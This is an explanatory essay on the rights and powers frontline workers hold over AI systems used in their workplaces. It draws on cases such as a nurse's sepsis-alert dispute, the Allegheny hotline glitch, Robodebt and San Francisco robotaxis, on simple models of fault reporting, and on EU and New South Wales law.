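# Giving frontline workers power over the AI systems deployed beside them

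## Workers, AI systems and the kinds of power at issue

Hospitals, warehouses, delivery firms, benefits offices and call centres run AI systems alongside staff who had no part in choosing the systems. Those staff may hold some power over them, such as a right to know about them, a seat on a committee, permission to overrule an output, or protection when they report a danger. Some of this power comes from new AI law, but most comes from workplace safety law, union contracts and professional rules that are older than the technology. Legislators wrote the safety laws with mines, factories and refineries in mind, and it is far from settled how well those laws apply to software.

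### A nurse and a sepsis alert

Hilke Schellmann's *AI enters the exam room*, in Scientific American, describes a case from a few years ago at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hospital protocol for a sepsis flag required giving intravenous fluids quickly, and the charge nurse told Hart to start them. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and Hart warned that so much fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

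This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case except to say that AI supports its staff's judgment. Nobody can know what the fluids would have done. In Hart's telling, though, Hart could see the catheter but had no authority to cancel the alert. The protocol had turned a prediction into an order, and avoiding that order depended on a doctor being within earshot.

Nurses should not simply ignore such scores, because a worker who overrules a good system can also hurt people. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* describes a randomised study of nearly 60,000 patients in which an hourly risk score, based on patterns in nurses' own record-keeping, cut the risk of death by 35.6%.

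### Workers, developers, deployers and hazards

Hart is a frontline worker, meaning someone who does the work that an AI system assists, directs or shares, and who neither chose nor built the system. The developer builds the system, and the deployer, usually the employer, puts it to use. One organisation can be both, as when Stanford Health Care and Mount Sinai began to develop tools in-house. This division of roles leaves responsibility unclear when something goes wrong. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, found that hospitals often expect nurses to work untested tools into their routine with no guidance on who answers for a tool's errors.

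A hazard is anything about a system or its use that could cause harm, whether or not it has. For example, a sepsis model that is right about most patients can still be hazardous in a hospital whose protocol makes no exception for kidney failure. Safety specialists call an event like Hart's a near miss because there was a real hazard but no injury.

AI is harder to define. Wells and Park count only tools that find statistical patterns in data, which excludes older bedside scores that add up points by fixed criteria set by experts. The distinction is sensible for researchers, but a nurse may see only a number on a screen with either kind of tool.

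### Three kinds of harm

An AI system at work can harm the worker, the people the worker serves, or the wider public. The law gives workers quite different powers depending on who is harmed.

Safety law has traditionally dealt with harm to workers. *Worker Power and Voice in the AI Response* (2024), from the Center for Labor and a Just Economy at Harvard Law School, describes Amazon warehouse staff who receive automatic warnings for spending too long "off task" and who report that they cannot take a toilet break without risking one. An injury or illness caused by that sort of pressure is a workplace safety issue, even if the cause is hard to prove.

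Hart's patient is one of the people whom workers serve, as are benefit claimants, passengers and callers. Workers have a weaker legal position when the danger is to the people they serve. Employers owe the general duty in US safety law to their own employees, and a legal right to refuse dangerous work usually depends on danger to the worker or a colleague. Hart was in no danger and so had to rely on professional standing.

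The wider public includes people with no connection to the workplace, such as pedestrians endangered when routing software sets delivery times that drivers cannot meet safely. Lawmakers have sometimes relied on workers to help protect such people. Stein (2026), writing for UCLA's Labor Occupational Safety and Health Program, notes that after the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, US employers had to consult employees when assessing hazards and planning for chemical accidents, partly to protect neighbouring communities.

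Call-centre nurses at the health company Kaiser Permanente told The Markup that monitoring tools and AI put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety (*Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare*, 2026). If they are right, the same pressure wears down nurses and worsens patient care, so their complaints about working conditions are also about care.

### The powers, from weakest to strongest

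The powers that workers hold, or could hold, differ mainly in how much of the decision they take out of the employer's hands.

1. Being told. The employer informs workers that a system is in use and perhaps what it does. The employer keeps the whole decision.

2. Being consulted. The employer has to hear workers out but may go ahead regardless. In 2023 UC Davis Health introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, on a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, had asked for a formal discussion before the rollout, as the union contract allowed. Beebe told Scientific American that management had few clear answers. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Whether the nurses' questions had anything to do with that is hard to tell.

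3. Inspecting. Workers or their representatives examine the thing for themselves. In a factory that means walking the floor. For an AI system it would mean seeing test results, error rates and records of past outputs.

4. Deciding jointly. The employer cannot act without workers' agreement. A joint safety committee, a standing body of worker and management members that reviews hazards and recommends changes, often falls short of this, because management can decline a recommendation. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy proposes something stronger: commissions of labour and management representatives that would negotiate minimum AI safety standards for a whole sector.

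5. Overriding or halting. To override is to decide against the system's output in a single case. To halt is to take the system out of use until someone has checked it. The difference in scale is large, since an override affects one patient and a halt affects all of them. Even the smaller power can be missing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* recounts another case of Beebe's, a leukaemia patient whom an algorithm had flagged for sepsis. Beebe was sure that the flag was wrong but needed a physician's approval to override it.

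The right to refuse dangerous work does not quite fit this order, because it lets workers withdraw their own labour without punishment but leaves the system running. Hart's refusal protected one patient but did not change the alert.

A workplace also doesn't have to grant these powers in sequence, and a strong power may be worth little without the weaker ones. Someone who may override a score but knows nothing about how it goes wrong can act only on a hunch. Sometimes nobody on site has the power to override. Wells and Park open with "Susan", a fictional nurse they assembled from real nurses' experiences. She spends a week looking for anyone on staff who can override the AI scheduling system, and turns up for the unwanted shift anyway.

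All of these powers depend on protection from retaliation, which is dismissal, discipline or any other disadvantage that an employer imposes because a worker raised a problem or used a right. A worker who asks an awkward question in a consultation takes a risk if the manager there also sets their shifts. Beebe felt that managers saw nurses with questions as resistant to technology, and one expert would speak to Scientific American only anonymously, fearing professional repercussions. Whistleblower protection laws are meant to address this fear by forbidding retaliation against people who report wrongdoing or danger.

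In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard names to two options for people unhappy with an organisation. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A nurse who resigns over a bad alert gives the hospital some sign of a problem, but the hospital loses the useful details of which alert was bad and for which patients.

### Where worker safety rights came from

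The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave workers a modest role in workplace safety. Its "walkaround right", Stein explains, obliged employers to let employees or their representatives accompany government inspectors around the site. It was not until 1989 that the federal safety agency issued voluntary guidelines encouraging employers to involve workers in shaping safety programmes.

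Britain went further, for reasons that bear directly on AI. In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the whole system. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) reports that work was then killing around 1,000 people a year in Britain, where nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules governed workplace safety. Only one in six of the accidents that employers reported under the Factories Act involved a breach of a specific regulation. New regulations took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, while industry kept changing. The committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), concluded that outside regulation had severe practical limits and that Britain needed "a more effectively self-regulating system", with responsibility on those who create risks and those who work with them. Robens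 also blamed accidents on "apathy", which some readers took as blaming the victims.

Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974. Regulations under the Act let recognised trade unions appoint safety representatives, as *How Real is Worker Involvement in Health and Safety?* recounts. These workers represent their colleagues on health and safety and have their own legal rights.

The formula for workers' safety rights that people still use came from Canada. Saskatchewan's Occupational Health Act of 1972 set out three rights, which The Safety Mag's *Nothing was the same after a decade* lists as the right to know about hazards, the right to participate through a workplace committee and the right to refuse unsafe work. In Ontario, the engineer James Ham led a royal commission after a strike by uranium miners at Elliot Lake. Ham (1976), in *Report of the Royal Commission on the Health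 and Safety of Workers*, argued for an "internal responsibility system" in which employers and workers deal with hazards together, with government backing. According to *Work in a Safer Generation*, from the Windsor, Ontario, occupational health centre WOHIS, a 1976 law let the minister order joint committees, and a 1978 law made them compulsory in many workplaces. The 1978 law took effect in 1979. *A Guide to the Occupational Health and Safety Act*, an Ontario handbook, covers an additional right to stop work, in joint and individual forms.

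The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, included much of this in its 1981 Occupational Safety and Health Convention (No. 155). The convention provides for informing and consulting workers' representatives, and for protecting workers who leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger. A Government of Canada (1986) paper on workplace pollution set out the rights to participate, to refuse and to know as a package, along with protection against reprisals.

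The Center for Labor and a Just Economy now argues, much as Robens did for industry, that AI moves too fast for anyone to legislate each use, so the law should build in worker participation instead. But Robens could assume that employers and workers, between them, knew the machinery, and with AI they may not. Cazes (2023), in *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, points out that an employer may be unable to explain an AI system to its workers because the developer has not disclosed how it works. A new AI function may also arrive in an update to existing software, which nobody treats as new technology requiring consultation.

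### The EU AI Act and its delayed timetable

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the main law that places duties on both the makers and the users of AI systems. It calls the developer a "provider", a term that also covers a company that commissions a system and sells it under its own name. A "deployer" is any body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal use, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* text. A hospital or warehouse operator that uses AI is a deployer. Its employees have no separate role under the Act, which mentions them mostly as people the deployer must inform or assigns to oversee the system.

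The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, deployers must, among other things, tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. They must also suspend the system when they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act.

As of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which legislators adopted in July, postponed them:

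| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Employment, education, credit assessment | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

The examples come from the National Law Review. The software managing a nurse's work could therefore come under the rules eight months before the medical device at the bedside does. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules may therefore never apply to an old sepsis model in a private hospital. Member states need not wait. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act lets them keep or pass laws more favourable to workers,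 and allows collective agreements that are more favourable too.

### Detection and correction

The value of any of these powers for AI depends on whether it helps detect hazards and whether anyone corrects the hazards that workers detect.

The old argument about detection is that the person beside the machine is the first to see that a guard is missing. Hart saw a catheter that the protocol did not account for, which fits this argument. But a system that errs slightly more often for one group of patients may look normal at every bedside, and even a worker willing to speak up can't report a pattern that appears only in the totals.

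Correction can fail even where detection works well. Stein reports that before the 2010 disaster at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, workers had noted 31 near misses and the employer had addressed none of them. Correcting an AI system can be harder still, because the employer may have to persuade a developer to change the product. Hart's case eventually reached the public AI Incident Database, whose *Nurses* page lists it with one report. The report is dated 17 February 2026, years after the argument in the emergency department, and its source was a journalist's article.

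## What workers notice about an AI system, and what they miss

Developers test AI systems on past or simulated cases, and employers then monitor them through aggregate measures such as error rates and average handling times. Workers see the same systems one case at a time. This makes it hard for them to judge overall performance, but they can see the details of each case well, including facts that never reached the system, such as the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart saw in Nevada.

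Many workers also learn how a case turned out, though this depends on the job. A ward nurse will usually find out whether a patient flagged for sepsis had it. But a hotline worker who sends an investigator to a family may never hear what happened, and a nurse on a telephone advice line loses contact with the patient when the call ends.

Workers also run into conditions that a developer did not foresee or did not test well enough. On 21 March 2023 a windstorm brought down a record number of trees in San Francisco. Two driverless taxis drove through caution tape, caught fallen overhead wires on their roofs and kept driving uphill until the tension in the wires stopped them. Firefighters wrote four reports about driverless cars that day, more than on any other day, according to Mission Local (2023).

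Sometimes there is no dashboard because nobody chose to collect the data. In *CPUC Status Conference* (2023), a presentation by San Francisco officials, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues pointed out that California regulators had no data on how often driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews, so the city had to rely on what its own staff wrote down.

### Hotline staff and a faulty score

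Some of the best evidence on whether workers catch a machine's errors comes from an accident involving the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses county records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases carry a "mandatory" label, though staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

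For a time, a technical glitch fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros for families that did have a history, so some scores were wrong. Researchers could not ethically have introduced these errors on purpose with real families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores staff saw.

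Staff investigated 66% of cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Home visits supported their judgment, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in that band whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others.

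A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool would have produced without the glitch, so the study does not show that staff could outperform a working tool. Staff still investigated most of the families that the glitch had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with an overall investigation rate of around 45% at the hotline. Below the top band, they showed no clear tendency to discount scores that were too high.

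De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that staff made good decisions despite the bad scores because they had heard the call, could still open the county's records, which held the correct history, and had learned the job before the tool existed. But the screeners do not seem to have found the glitch. The researchers suggest that if the tool had displayed its inputs, staff might have spotted the fault, or might have trusted the display and stopped looking at the records. Each good decision helped one family, but the tool went on producing bad scores. If the county had compared staff decisions with the scores as they were made, it might have found the fault sooner, even if no one realised there was something to report.

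Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the same tool for bias in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), decisions that simply followed the tool would have been racially biased, and workers reduced the bias by overriding the tool.

An AI system can also correct workers' errors. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers a risk score reduced racial disparities in which low-risk children were investigated. The score may have prompted workers to judge low-scoring Black children by the standard they already applied to other low-risk children. Some of the faults workers think they notice in a system will be their own errors.

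### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as pilots in highly automated cockpits sometimes do. In an error of commission, a person acts on a mistaken flag despite evidence against it. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research that found people over-rely on machines more when tasks are complex or time is short, and less when they have to answer to others for their decisions. Some people have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, and stop using a good tool after seeing it make mistakes.

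More recent studies of doctors are less encouraging than the hotline. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. All 44 doctors had taken a course on using AI, including how to check its output. The trial was small, and because it used written cases, the doctors could not see a patient whose appearance might have contradicted the advice.

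Skill can fade as well. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Another change over the same months, such as a different mix of patients, could explain the drop. But if AI was the cause, a deployed system can weaken the skills of the workers an employer relies on to catch its errors.

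The hotline result is harder to generalise because the staff had learned to read raw records before they saw a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people who joined after the tool arrived would do as well, but could not answer that from their data.

A worker can often check a claim about the present, such as whether a patient has a catheter. Forecasts are harder to check, since nobody at a child-welfare hotline can see whether a child will come to harm next year. People also tend to forecast worse than statistical models do. So a worker's disagreement with an AI system deserves more weight when it is about a visible fact than when it is about a prediction, unless the worker knows something that the system doesn't.

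### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for reclaiming welfare payments from people whose income had supposedly been too high. It used simple automation with no machine learning. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme often took a year's income from tax records and spread it evenly. A person might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and properly claim benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year, that income becomes $1,000 a fortnight, so the person seems to have been earning while on benefits and gets a bill for a debt that does not exist.

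Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the Department of Human Services, noticed that the Robodebt process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy or calculate a debt properly. In early 2016 Taylor told a supervisor and an internal help desk, then an assistant director and a director, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In January 2017 the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff by email that nothing had changed in how the department assessed income. Taylor replied that Campbell was being misled, The Canberra Times reports. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme lists the reply among its exhibits under the subject line "Respectful correction". The commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

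Johnson (2023), writing for the Canberra news site Riotact, describes anonymous submissions in which other frontline staff told the commission that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. Staff who come forward after a scandal may remember being more certain than they were at the time, but Taylor's emails date from that period.

The department had also run a pilot in 2015 with 2,600 people. About 60% did not respond to its attempts to contact them, far more than planners had assumed. Someone drafted a briefing on the results for the department's head, but an email from that November recorded that the briefing would not proceed.

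The department added a manual step in early 2017 but kept averaging incomes until November 2019, nearly four years after Taylor's first warnings. By then, two recipients had taken it to court. The government closed the scheme on 30 June 2020. The scheme had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff on new programmes, and processes for managers to review and answer staff feedback. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) concluded that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. NACC (2026) found that one of them had intentionally misled officials in another department while the proposal was being prepared.

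Robodebt is weak evidence that workers can find faults in modern AI, because the fault was in arithmetic that an experienced officer could redo by hand. It is much better evidence that reporting a fault may not get it corrected, since staff found the problem early and described it accurately to the right people, but their employer continued the scheme.

### Robotaxis in San Francisco

San Francisco's firefighters kept encountering Cruise and Waymo's driverless taxis at emergencies, though they had not chosen the taxis, did not use them and did not work for either company. From early 2023 they recorded these encounters on the fire department's "Unusual Occurrence" form, and by June there were so many that the department renamed the reports "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". Mission Local counted 55 reports by 8 August.

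The reports describe specific incidents. In January a Cruise car stopped on a hose while firefighters were putting out an outdoor fire. In June a Waymo employee took more than eight minutes to clear a car that was blocking a fire engine inside its station. In July a Cruise car outside a burning apartment building took up the space a truck needed for its ladder.

The department passed its findings to the city, which took them to the California Public Utilities Commission, the agency that licenses commercial robotaxi services. On 7 August Nicholson and colleagues told the commission about roughly 50 written reports of interference, which they sorted into types such as blocking a route, coming too close to crew or equipment, and entering an emergency scene. They also had almost 600 reports of driverless-car incidents of every kind since driverless operations began, and they thought these were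 a fraction of the real number. The companies did not disclose their own counts.

Three days later the commission let both companies run commercial services across the whole city at all hours, with no limit on fleet size. According to the City and County of San Francisco's motion to suspend the decision, the commission acknowledged at the time that the cars had interfered with first responders. Within two weeks of the decision, a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, a passenger went to hospital, and Cruise agreed to take half its fleet off the streets, according to Hetzner (2023), *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis*.

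Some less dramatic changes more directly addressed the problems firefighters had described. By October the city was sending the companies the locations of active fires electronically, and both companies said they had improved their software. SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023), a presentation to the county transportation authority's board, judged it too early to tell whether any of this was working. In 2026 California adopted rules requiring companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and allowing local emergency officials to issue electronic orders to clear an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. These rules closely match the firefighters' complaints, but they also followed a long public consultation and a serious crash, so it is hard to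 know how much the firefighters' reports contributed.

The 55 reports were good at identifying types of failure that crash statistics leave out, but they cannot show how dangerous robotaxis were overall. Driverless cars covered about 7 million miles in the city in 2022, roughly 0.2% of all driving there, and nobody was counting how often human drivers blocked fire engines. SFCTA points out that a robotaxi fleet in effect has a single driver, so if a firefighter sees one car make an error, every other car may be prone to it. This makes a single good report about an AI system more useful than a report about one careless motorist.

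Firefighters had an advantage over Taylor because their employer had no stake in the cars. Their chief, Jeanine Nicholson, took the complaint to the regulator in person.

### Kaiser's call-centre nurses

Kaiser Permanente's advice nurses take calls from patients and decide how urgently each one needs care. Nurses told The Markup that in summer 2024 Kaiser began testing an AI tool that rated the empathy and tone of nurses and patients on these calls. One nurse said the tool did not understand the job and "would grade us wrong all the time". Nurses petitioned management for patient privacy, more transparency and room for professional judgment. The tests ended that November, and union representatives heard that managers might bring the tool back.

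The timing suggests that the petition helped, but Kaiser would not discuss the tool and may have had its own reasons for stopping. It is also unclear how often the ratings were wrong. Nurses have a motive to think poorly of software that grades them, but they are also among the few people who know why a good call might sound brisk.

Their wider complaint is about time pressure. Seven current and former nurses said that managers routinely criticize calls longer than 15 minutes. Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance. The nurses can't say for certain that this pressure has harmed patients, because they don't see what happens after the call. A 2024 public records request found no patient complaints to the state regulator about Kaiser's call times, but this is weak reassurance because a patient whose nurse cut a call short may not know that anything was missing.

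Some conditions the nurses describe would also make errors harder to catch. They say they often get 30 seconds or less between calls when lines are busy. One union representative has seen colleagues receive lower performance scores for going against the software's recommendation. Time pressure encourages over-reliance on the software, and the risk of a lower score gives nurses a reason to let an error pass even when they have spotted it.

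### What workers tend to miss

The Kaiser nurses' difficulty is common, because harm often appears away from where the work happens, in another department or in a claimant's home. Robodebt's worst consequences were of this kind. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after they were pursued under the scheme, and the agency could not say how many such deaths there had been.

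Workers are also very unlikely to notice small statistical biases on the job. Debru Carthan, who sits on a Kaiser union coalition's committee on AI, worries that the tone tool could mark down nurses from some cultures. No nurse could establish that from one set of scores. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases for one group of people and 8% for another, and a worker handles 50 cases from each group a month. The worker can expect five errors a month in one group and four in the other, a difference that is easy to overlook. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, someone would need about 3,200 cases from each group. One worker would take more than five years to handle that many, while 200 such workers pooling their records would take about ten days, provided that somebody can tell which outputs were wrong.

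Slow drift is also hard to notice. When a system gets slightly worse each month, there is no particular day when workers would think to complain, and newer staff never saw it work better.

Workers can also miss faults that look like normal output. The Allegheny glitch produced ordinary scores between 1 and 20, most of them close to the right number. Someone would have reported a score of 400 that same morning. Faults may be even harder to spot in systems that write text, because a false sentence in a patient summary can read as smoothly as a true one. Staff can catch the error if they know the patient or check the source, but checking takes much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

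A system can also do a lot of good overall while the people who use it see it fail. Kaiser says its alert for deteriorating hospital patients saves about 500 lives a year. Nurses told KQED that it gives inaccurate alarms and misses some patients who are getting worse quickly. Both accounts could well be true, because nurses remember the wrong alarms and the company's estimate doesn't show the circumstances in which the alert fails.

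### The chance that anyone reports a fault

A simple model helps show when having many observers makes up for the weakness of each. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study.

Suppose that 200 workers use a system with a fault. Each has a 2% chance of noticing it, and 30% of those who notice report it. The chance that a given worker reports the fault is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. If the workers are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

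1 − (1 − 0.006)^200 ≈ 70%.

Although 98% of workers notice nothing, the fault will probably come to light. If 60% of those who notice it make a report, the chance of that rises to about 91%. Doubling the chance of noticing would have the same effect, but an employer may find it easier to make reporting safe and simple than to make people more observant. Without either improvement, the chance in a workplace with 20 staff is only 11%, which is a reason to pool reports from many small employers.

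The weak point is the assumption of independence. Workers at one employer tend to have the same training, see the same screen and lack the same information. Suppose that half of all faults are invisible to everyone on the job, and that each worker has a 4% chance of noticing one of the rest. The average chance of noticing is still 2%, but the results are quite different:

| Assumption | Chance of a report | Chance if reporting doubles |
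|---|---|---|
| Workers notice independently | 70% | 91% |
| Half of faults are invisible to all workers | 46% | 50% |
| All 200 workers notice the same things | 2% | 2% |

In the middle row, encouraging reports and legally protecting the workers who make them cannot raise detection above 50%, because nobody has anything to report for the other half of faults. Only a different kind of check would catch those, such as an audit of pooled records or observations from a worker in another part of the organisation who sees what happens later. Real workplaces probably lie between the first row and the last, depending on the fault. For example, a car parked on a fire hose is near the top, while a two-point difference in error rates between groups is near the bottom.

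### False alarms

Robodebt and the robotaxis are well known partly because the workers turned out to be right. Nobody keeps a list of the warnings that proved wrong, so cases like these make worker reports look more reliable than they are. A false alarm takes time to investigate, and the loss can be much greater if the employer switches off a good system in the meantime.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 50 of 1,000 deployed AI systems (5%) are hazardous. Workers report 70% of the hazardous systems (35) and 20% of the 950 sound ones (190). About 16% of the 225 reported systems are therefore hazardous.

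Roughly five out of six reports would be false alarms because sound systems far outnumber hazardous ones, even though workers are much more likely to report a hazardous system than a sound one. A report still raises the chance of a hazard from 5% to 16%, while a system with no report has a chance of about 2%. A 16% chance is high enough to justify checking the system promptly. An automatic shutdown would be hard to justify in most cases, because it would switch off 190 sound systems to stop 35 hazardous ones. It would be easier to justify if the possible harm is severe and the work can go on safely without the system for a few days.

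A second report from a separate workplace using the same system would raise the chance to about 39%, and a third to about 69%. These figures hold only if the reports are independent. Reports from three colleagues who have read the same worried message in a group chat are little more evidence than a report from one of them.

Encouraging people to report also produces more false alarms. If reporting doubles for hazardous and sound systems alike, workers would flag about 91% of the hazardous ones but also about 36% of the sound ones. They would catch ten more of the 50 hazardous systems, but the number of systems to check would rise from 225 to nearly 390, and the share of those that are hazardous would fall to about 12%. Whoever receives the reports will need more staff to check them, or a quick way to tell a specific problem, such as a firefighter's account of a blocked ladder, from a general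 dislike of the machine.

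## Rights to information and inspection

People who know what a system is supposed to do make fewer mistaken reports about it. In the illustrative figures for false alarms, workers reported 35 hazardous systems and 190 sound ones. If better information let them rule out half of the sound ones, the hazardous share of reported systems would rise from 16% to 27%, and workers would still report all 35 hazardous ones. Information can also prompt reports that nobody would otherwise make, because workers can't attribute a problem to a system they have never heard of.

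### Telling a fault from intended behaviour

Suppose a warehouse picker's target rises overnight from 100 items an hour to 120. The software may have lost its data on the distances between shelves, or a manager may have raised the target on purpose. Either could be a hazard, and the strain on the picker is the same, but the remedy is to repair the software in the first case and to argue with the manager in the second.

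To tell whether a target that pushes people hard is a fault or the intended result, a picker has to know that software sets the target and what the software is for. Such a target is intended if the system was built to maximise output, but a fault if it was built to keep the pace sustainable. Workers also need to see the system's inputs, because many faults start there. Screeners at the Allegheny hotline were not shown the zeros that a glitch had put in place of families' real histories. Workers should also be told the conditions in which the developer already expects errors. A nurse who learns that nobody tested a sepsis model on dialysis patients has good reason to doubt the model when it flags one.

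Finally, workers need to know what has changed recently. If the picker's target jumped the morning after an update, the update is the likely cause. FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* reports that Safe Work Australia, the national safety policy body, warned in July 2026 that changing an existing AI system can introduce new risks or alter old ones. If an employer informs staff only at launch, the description they received may be wrong after the first update.

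Most workers could get all this from a page or two, with no source code. Checking the page's accuracy is harder, because someone has to look at the system's settings, past outputs and test results. Pekarek and Healy (2026), in *Digitisation, not dehumanisation*, point out that a worker who suspects that an algorithm is creating unsafe workloads will struggle to prove it without access to the system. This is the argument for a right to inspect the system as well as a right to be told about it.

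### The New South Wales Act

New South Wales became the first Australian state to write digital systems into its workplace safety law when its parliament passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 on 12 February. The upper house vote was 20 to 17.

The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". According to *Australia* (Zhang, Handisurya and Budhwani, 2026), the original bill also listed software, but parliament removed the word out of concern that it would cover ordinary email and messaging. The definition is still very broad. It probably covers a bedside score that adds up points by fixed rules, or simple arithmetic of the Robodebt kind, as easily as a neural network. This avoids a dispute about what counts as AI.

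The new duties fall on any "person conducting a business or undertaking", a term in Australian safety law that includes companies. Such a business is responsible for the workers it engages and for any others whose activities it directs or influences. It must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk.

A separate duty covers systems that allocate work. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) lists four risks that the business must consider:

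- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

A business can easily meet a duty to consider these risks in name only, but one that has thought seriously about them should have a record, and an inspector could start by asking for it. Zhang and colleagues report a maximum penalty of about A$2.3 million, ten years in prison, or both for the most serious breaches of safety duties.

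Entry permit holders are union officials whom the state's Industrial Relations Commission has authorised to enter workplaces over safety matters. Under the Act, a permit holder who suspects a breach of safety law can require the business to give "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a digital work system relevant to the suspected breach.

This changes less than much of the debate implied. SafeWork NSW, the state safety regulator, explains in *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* that permit holders already had the right to inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach, including a digital one. They did not have a right to be given help. This matters in practice because an official who may lawfully inspect a rostering system, but has no login and doesn't know which menu sets the work rate, will not find out much.

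The official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice before entering. A business could change a setting in two days, so an official would want to see records of how the system ran on the days in question as well as its current state. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* puts the maximum fine for refusing to help at A$66,770 for a company and A$13,310 for an individual. If the two sides disagree about an entry, either can call in a SafeWork NSW inspector, or the Industrial Relations Commission can deal with the dispute.

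The power is also limited to suspected breaches that relate to or affect a worker, according to Greenwood (2026) in *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, an article for the employers' group Business NSW. An official would therefore have trouble using it to inspect a sepsis alert that endangered patients, unless the alert also harmed nurses, for example by overloading them.

### What is in force

According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026*, only the provisions for developing guidelines on the inspection power took effect when the Act received assent on 18 February. SafeWork NSW must consult the public before it issues the guidelines, and it planned two rounds of talks with selected groups, followed by four to six weeks of public consultation on a draft. Everything else in the Act, including the new duties, will start on a date the state government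 announces, at least one month after the guidelines come out.

In June 2026 SafeWork NSW still listed only the guideline provisions as in force, and by November there was no sign of finished guidelines or a start date. Given the one-month wait, the inspection power is very unlikely to be in force in early December. Employers have duties in the meantime, since the regulator says the first new duty clarifies one that businesses already owe.

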